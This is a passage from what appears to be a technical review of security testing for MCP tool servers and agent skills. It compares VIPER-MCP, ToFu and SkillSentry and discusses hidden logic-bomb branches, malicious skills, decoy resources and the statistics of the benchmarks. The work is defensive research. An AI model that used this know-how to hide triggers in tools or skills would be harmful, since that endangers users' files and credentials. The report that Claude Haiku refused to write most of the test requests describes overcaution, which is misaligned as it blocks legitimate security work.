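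Agents often tidy up arguments in this way, which can make a flawed tool look safe. The same tool might fail with a model that passes values on unchanged.

### The 106 flaws and the comparison with other scanners

Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 public repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. They counted a flaw only if a request led the agent to the right tool, the test value reached the operation, and the operation had an observable effect. So far, 67 have received identifiers in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. The total does not measure how common such flaws are, because VIPER-MCP can confirm a flaw only in a server it can run.

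The researchers also compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 without.

| System | Flawed servers missed | Flawless servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 10 (7.7%) | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 (63.8%) | 56 (43.1%) |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 95 (73.1%) | 32 (24.6%) |

MCPSafetyScanner tests servers as they run, without using their code to guide the tests, and it often failed to reach the function with the flaw. Cisco's scanner, as the researchers set it up, judged servers by their descriptions and settings, which may not reveal a flaw in the code.

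The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because it had discovered 67 of the 130 flawed servers itself. Sun and colleagues attribute its ten misses to kinds of flaw that it does not look for, so all ten must be among the other 63, a miss rate of about 16%. This is still far below the other scanners' overall miss rates, but the paper does not give their results for the 63 separately.

Removing parts of VIPER-MCP had a large effect:

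| Version | Flawed servers missed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 10 (7.7%) |
| Without the pass that matches a flow to a tool | 45 (34.6%) |
| With random choice of the request to revise | 53 (40.8%) |
| With a single kind of revision | 44 (33.8%) |

The second row is good evidence that tool selection limits what a test can reach. Without information on which tool contained the suspicious code, VIPER-MCP had 35 more misses, even though it had already found that code. The third row shows that revising requests is of limited use unless the system can identify which ones came close.

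The method also needs a model that will write the tests. In an experiment with five smaller models, the researchers had one model write and score the requests and another act as the agent. VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 83 to 88 servers, depending on the agent, when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the requests, but in no more than two when Claude Haiku 4.5 did, because Haiku refused to write most of them.

### Calling the tools directly

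A tester can avoid the tool-selection problem by leaving out the agent. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) uses a model only to choose security checks for each tool and write the first inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer then calls the tool. The paper reports 253 confirmed bugs in 118 of 273 working servers, and 231 of the bugs appeared within a minute of fuzzing per tool. The total includes 115 cases in which a tool merely returned hostile text unchanged.

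The researchers ran VIPER-MCP on the same 273 servers. Its code analysis flagged 48 of them, but its agent confirmed a flaw in only 11. An unconfirmed alert may still be correct. On one server, the agent sent the tool an ordinary public web address, so the test could not have exposed the flaw that ToFu found there. Four of the 11 confirmed flaws are also questionable, because they were in tools meant to run whatever code or command they receive, which Sun and colleagues' own definition excludes. VIPER-MCP's record of no false alarms may therefore not hold on other servers.

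Direct calls do not always reach a tool's main code. ToFu found nothing in some servers that other scanners had flagged, and about 63% of these servers failed to start, stopped responding or rejected every input before the main code ran. Finding a bug through direct calls also does not show that an agent would ever send the input that triggers it.

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches to find errors in tool documentation. It first fuzzes a tool directly to find arguments that break it, then has a model write a realistic request that might lead an agent to use those arguments. In one example, a map search tool fails on addresses longer than 100 characters, a limit missing from its description.

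*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a search similar to VIPER-MCP's to the code of agents themselves. Its tool, AgentFuzz, looks for taint-style flaws that a malicious request could exploit, and its findings have received 23 CVE identifiers.

### Accidental flaws and deliberate triggers

In a taint-style flaw, the code visibly links an argument to a dangerous operation. The developer forgot a check and usually had no reason to hide the link, so VIPER-MCP can find it in the code and target it.

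A logic bomb can run without using any data from the request. If code deletes a fixed folder on a certain date, VIPER-MCP's first stage would have no suspicious flow to report, so VIPER-MCP would write no requests to test it. Connor is more likely to detect this kind of code, provided that an ordinary request calls the function and the model flags the date check as suspicious.

A tool's stated purpose is a poor guide to its hidden branches, because whoever hid the branch also wrote the description. If the description of `sync` mentions only synchronising a folder, Connor will generate a request only for that. A model that had read the code could write a request to mirror the folder, and the agent would probably set `mode` to "mirror". An earlier request could create some of the missing state, for example by uploading the copies that the later call deletes. Such sequences matter in practice,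 since 302 of the 365 vulnerabilities that Wu and colleagues confirmed in 20 agent applications required more than one tool.

A good test might take its requests from the code but still judge the results against the purpose stated in the tool's description. The code can show that `sync` deletes files, but the tester needs the description to know whether the tool's author disclosed this.

Connor already has most of what this would require, but it gives its code summaries only to the model that judges each step, not to the one that writes requests. It could therefore warn about "mirror" mode without ever sending a request for it. After setting the sandbox's clock, the tester could check the warning with a second round of requests based on the summaries.

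## SkillSentry: tests drawn from a skill's source code and run among decoys

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, August 2026) checks agent skills before anyone installs them. It writes its tests from a skill's source code, whereas Connor bases its requests on a tool's stated purpose. It looks for suspicious behaviour in the source, creates the conditions that behaviour needs, and runs the skill to see what happens. On three benchmarks it detected between 95% and 99.5% of harmful skills. A version that ran skills without reading them first detected between 2% and 8%.

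### From the source code to a test

SkillSentry first uses a model to draw up a *capability contract*, which sets out what the advertised task permits. The model works from the skill's description, the user's inputs and the deployer's rules. For a document formatter, the contract would cover reading the chosen document and writing the formatted version. The contract includes only the permissions the task needs, so requesting more doesn't extend it.

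SkillSentry then reads the skill's instructions, scripts and dependencies, looking for behaviour that might exceed the contract. For each instance, it writes a test plan that states the possible trigger, the expected action, why the action may go too far, and what evidence would show it had happened. Each part must cite a passage in the package. A reviewer model, which Li and colleagues call the semantic critic, discards any plan that the cited passages do not support.

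### One decoy for each condition

A fresh sandbox often lacks the file, credential or service that a hidden branch looks for. SkillSentry therefore prepares two environments. The ordinary one contains only what the task needs. The "honey world" adds a *decoy resource*, which is a fake file, credential or service for the suspected code to find. SkillSentry marks and monitors the decoy.

SkillSentry adds as little as possible to each test. If the source checks for a certain credentials file, the decoy is that file rather than a folder of tempting ones. If the run passes this check and stops at another, the next test adds the second condition too, provided both the source and the trace support it. The process ends when the run reaches the behaviour or no supported change is left.

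Li and colleagues took the idea from the decoy documents and fake passwords that defenders plant to detect intruders. Any contact with those raises an alarm, but contact with a decoy in SkillSentry proves little, since a search tool may have good reason to open every file in a folder.

The skill's own conditions hold during the run, so SkillSentry avoids the main weakness of forced execution, which can record effects that no real input would cause.

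### Four runs and three verdicts

For each test, SkillSentry runs the same task four times, with and without the skill in both the ordinary environment and the one that contains the decoy. The two runs in each environment use the same agent, budget and starting state.

The runs without the skill show what the agent does by itself. If the agent deletes a temporary file in both runs of a pair, SkillSentry doesn't attribute the deletion to the skill and drops it from its findings. Comparing the two environments then shows whether the decoy triggered any new behavior.

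A remaining effect counts only if it was completed and the cited source explains it. A failed command or the agent's own account of what it did is not enough. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which describes another sandbox for skills, also distinguishes an agent's statements from the recorded system calls, network traffic and file changes. Finally, a model checks whether the advertised task needed the effect, a review that can downgrade a finding but not create one.

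There are three possible verdicts:

- **Unsafe:** the skill caused at least one completed effect outside the contract.
- **No verified violation:** every required test ran to completion without such an effect.
- **Unresolved:** SkillSentry could not test some of the behaviour it was supposed to test.

The third verdict keeps an unreached branch from being counted as safe. *SkillHarm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through skills, found that when agents appeared safe, it was largely because they had never opened the file containing the attack. *AgentTrap* (2026), a benchmark with 91 malicious tasks, likewise reports untriggered attacks separately from those the agent blocked.

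### A cleanup helper that never asked

One of the skills in the experiments, Oura Briefing, includes a script that cleans up temporary files. The script contains no confirmation check, although its documentation describes it as deleting files only after the user confirms. Skill Vetter, a scanner in which a model reads the package without running it, relied on the documentation and rated the skill normal.

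SkillSentry put fake files in the folder that the script cleans and ran the task without confirming any deletion. Files disappeared only when the skill was enabled. SkillSentry repeated the deletion test and got the same result.

The decoys were necessary here because SkillSentry does not count a command that has no effect. In an empty folder, the script's deletion command would have run but changed nothing.

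This is good evidence that the skill deletes files without asking, but it doesn't show why. SkillSentry labelled the skill malicious, although a developer could have forgotten to write the check. The skill comes from SkillTrustBench, a benchmark that includes careless code among its risks. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) explains that many of the insecure skills it found came from developers with no harmful intent. Someone can decide whether the cleanup needs an approval step without knowing the developer's intent.

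### `sync` as a skill

Suppose a skill contains the invented `sync` script and describes it only as synchronising a folder with remote storage. The contract would permit reading the folder and uploading changes. SkillSentry should find the call in the source that deletes remote copies and the three conditions that must hold before it runs. It could then write a task such as "Mirror my project folder to the backup storage", which makes the agent likely to set `mode` to "mirror".

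The decoy would be a marked copy in the storage. A test run on the 15th would stop at the date check. From the source and the trace together, the tester would have good reason to set the sandbox's clock to the first of the month for the next test. The three cases that Li and colleagues describe in detail involve files, folders and credentials, so a tester might have to add a way to control the clock. Without it, the correct verdict would be "unresolved".

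With the clock set, the four runs should look like this:

| Environment | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: the 15th, storage empty | agent uploads the folder | script uploads the folder |
| With decoy: the 1st, one marked copy in storage | agent uploads the folder, copy remains | script uploads the folder, copy disappears |

The deletion happens in only one of the four runs. The verdict is "unsafe" because the description doesn't mention the deletion. If the description had disclosed a monthly cleanup, the contract would allow the deletion, and the verdict would probably be "no verified violation" with the same code and trace. A host deciding which calls need approval should therefore look at the trace as well as the verdict.

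The comparison can also hide a side effect. "Mirror" often means removing whatever no longer exists in the original folder, so the agent might delete the marked copy even without the skill. SkillSentry would then discard the script's deletion as something the agent does anyway. That is fair for assigning blame, but unhelpful to someone who wants a list of everything the script can do.

### Detection on three benchmarks

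Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with seven configurations of existing scanners. The table shows SkillSentry and two of the strongest.

| | SkillSentry | Skill Vetter (with OpenClaw) | Cisco Skill Scanner (with a model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmfulSkillBench: harmful skills detected | 99.50% | 89.00% | 5.00% |
| SkillTrustBench: harmful skills detected | 96.12% | 97.52% | 97.03% |
| SkillTrustBench: clean skills flagged | 4.15% | 49.48% | 53.68% |
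| MalSkillBench: harmful skills detected | 94.74% | 98.73% | 96.15% |
| MalSkillBench: clean skills flagged | 2.33% | 3.88% | 38.78% |

SkillSentry's clearest advantage is on SkillTrustBench, where all three detected about the same share of harmful skills but the other two flagged around half of the clean ones. Many legitimate skills run commands or use credentials, and a scanner that only reads the package can easily mistake this for an attack. SkillSentry's F1 score was 96.08%, compared with 90.14% for the best of the others.

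On MalSkillBench, SkillSentry came second, with an F1 of 96.43% against Skill Vetter's 97.44%. The two scores may come from different sets of skills. SkillSentry's figures are consistent with 54 detections among 57 harmful skills and one false alarm among 43 clean ones, or a multiple of these numbers. Skill Vetter's are consistent with the whole collection of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 clean skills. If SkillSentry's sample was that small, the difference between the scores could easily be due to chance.

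SkillSentry's most impressive-looking result, 99.50% on *HarmfulSkillBench*, is the weakest evidence of how well it triggers dormant paths. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark from 200 skills whose advertised purpose, such as fraud or cyberattacks, breaks AI companies' usage policies. They left out all scripts, so the benchmark has no hidden code branches. It also has no clean skills, so a scanner could score 100% by flagging everything.

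SkillSentry may also flag a skill in this benchmark for reasons largely unrelated to why the skill was included. EmotionWise, one of the benchmark's 200 skills, is advertised as sending text to an outside service and returning emotion scores. SkillSentry accepted the request to that service but flagged the skill because the run also read local files and credentials and completed two shell commands.

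In further tests, SkillSentry also did better on average than the other scanners on harmful skills that had been rewritten to escape detection.

### Running skills with and without reading them first

Li and colleagues removed the parts of SkillSentry one at a time to find out what each contributes. The most informative comparison is between reading the code, running it, and doing both.

| Version | HarmfulSkillBench | SkillTrustBench | MalSkillBench |
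|---|---|---|---|
| Running only | 2% | 8% | 4% |
| Reading only | 78% | 80% | 84% |
| Both, without decoys | 78% | 80% | 84% |
| Full system | 99.5% | 96.1% | 94.7% |

The percentages show the share of harmful skills detected. Running skills without guidance raised no false alarms on the two benchmarks with clean skills, but it missed nearly all the harmful ones. Reading alone detected about four in five harmful skills and wrongly flagged 12% of the clean skills on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench. Without decoys, combining reading and running detected exactly the same share as reading alone, which suggests that the benefit of running depends on giving the code decoys to find.

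These figures need some caution because the samples appear to be very small. Most of the results from tests with parts of SkillSentry removed are consistent with samples of 25 harmful and 25 clean skills from each mixed benchmark and 50 skills from HarmfulSkillBench, although the paper describes only its timing experiment as sampled. If those sizes are right, running alone found 4 of 100 harmful skills and reading alone found 80, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance. For SkillTrustBench alone, the 95% interval for the detection rate is roughly 1% to 26% for running and 59% to 93% for reading.

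Smaller differences in the same experiment are much less reliable. The full system's figures repeat the main results, so they do not come from the small sample used for the other versions. Removing the final review should leave detection unchanged or raise it, because the review can only downgrade findings. But the version without it detected 76% of harmful skills on SkillTrustBench, 20 points less than the full system, which suggests that the two sets of figures are not comparable. Either the small sample was harder or the results vary a lot from run to run, and in both cases we cannot tell from the table how much the decoys added.

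The same problem affects the false-alarm rates. Li and colleagues report that removing the check for completed effects raised the average false-alarm rate from 3% to 34%. The 34% is the average of two rates, one of which is 50% on MalSkillBench, and that is consistent with one false alarm among two clean skills. The researchers may have left out skills whose verdict was "unresolved", but they do not explain how they scored them. A tester would need to know, because leaving them out can make a system look better than it is.

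### Why unguided runs found so little

Li and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary tasks rarely meet the conditions of hidden triggers. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, supports the general point. The researchers analysed 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and ran all but three, without first selecting the suspicious ones. Half of the skills contained evidence that they could run shell commands, but the researchers recorded only 518 skills, about one in twelve of the total, doing so. They attribute the gap to the fact that a single session exercises only a few code paths.

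Even the one-in-twelve figure may be too high, because most of the skills had no control run without the skill. Among those that did, the agent used a shell and read environment variables in every control run, so these actions were not evidence of what the skills did. SkillSentry addresses this problem with paired runs.

Pandey and colleagues also found a family of skills with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. No skill file refers to the script, so their test never ran it. SkillSentry could find such a script in its reading pass and write a test for it. It did something similar with Mission Control, a skill that advertises a read-only dashboard. The skill's optional setup helper makes a shared log folder writable by every user of the machine.

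However, hidden triggers probably don't fully explain the 4% on MalSkillBench. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) used a model to generate 3,214 of the benchmark's malicious skills, then ran each one in a sandbox with an ordinary request that matched its advertised purpose. They kept a skill with harmful code only if the system-call record or a model's reading of it confirmed the harmful behaviour. They kept a skill that hides instructions in text if the agent followed or recognised those instructions.

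Many of these skills therefore act without any special condition, so an unguided run should have triggered more than 4% of them. SkillSentry may have triggered some but been unable to report them, because its rules require a passage in the source that explains each effect. The agent may also have refused, or the simulated environment may have lacked something that Guo and colleagues' sandbox provided. The low figure is good evidence that SkillSentry depends on its reading pass, but weaker evidence that harmful code rarely runs by itself.

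### One to two minutes per skill

SkillSentry took an average of 52 seconds per skill on HarmfulSkillBench, 78 on MalSkillBench and 119 on SkillTrustBench, each measured on 200 skills. Skill Vetter took 16 to 22 seconds. On SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry sent its model about 188,000 tokens per skill, roughly 60 times as many as Skill Vetter.

Two minutes is a short wait for a company that wants to install one skill, but the time adds up across a whole marketplace. ClawHub, one of the largest marketplaces, had 66,157 skills in April 2026, and testing them one after another at 119 seconds each would take about three months.

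An operator could save most of that time by running only the skills that a faster static analysis flags. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with their own system in *From Instructions to Exploits*. Their static analysis reduced the 66,157 skills to 2,473 candidates, which they ran among synthetic files and fake credentials. They then reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious. At SkillSentry's speed, running 2,473 skills would take three and a half days, but any malicious skill that the static analysis missed would never be run.

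### A simulated world and a single model

When SkillSentry tests a skill, a language model simulates the services that the skill contacts. In the `sync` example, the simulated storage might confirm a deletion that the real service would refuse, which could create a false finding. It might also leave out of its reply a detail that the script needs to continue, which could hide a real finding.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a false-positive rate of 31.2% for tools simulated by a model, and notes that more realistic environments consistently produce higher rates of unsafe behaviour. Current models should be better at simulation than those of 2024, but it would still be sensible to retest important findings with a real service and a disposable account.

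SkillSentry also needs source code that a model can read and understand. It could not write a useful plan for a remote server whose operator does not share the code, and it would probably struggle with code as well hidden as the xz Utils backdoor. Even after reading that code, a tester could not add a decoy that satisfies the backdoor's signature check.

A test can also fail to trigger dormant code by chance. The NuGet packages' shutdowns are partly random, so if a skill made a single query through one of them, a run with the right date would still end normally four times out of five. SkillSentry can repeat a test with different random seeds, but the tester would have to know that one repetition is not enough.

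In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the tests and judged the results. Li and colleagues also tried different pairings of four models. The average score was 93.57% when one model did both jobs and 73.89% when two different models split them. They explain the gap by saying that a judge may misread a revealing trace if it understands the behaviour permitted by the contract differently from the model that wrote the tests.

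The scores compare the verdicts with the benchmarks' own labels, so the advantage reflects more than a model's consistency with itself. But the 20-point gap also means that the verdict depends heavily on how a model interprets a skill's purpose. A model that misinterprets the purpose at the start is likely to repeat the mistake when it judges the result. Guo and colleagues used different models to generate and verify their malicious skills for this reason. A tester using SkillSentry could keep the matched pair, which scored better, and have a person read the contract before the first run.
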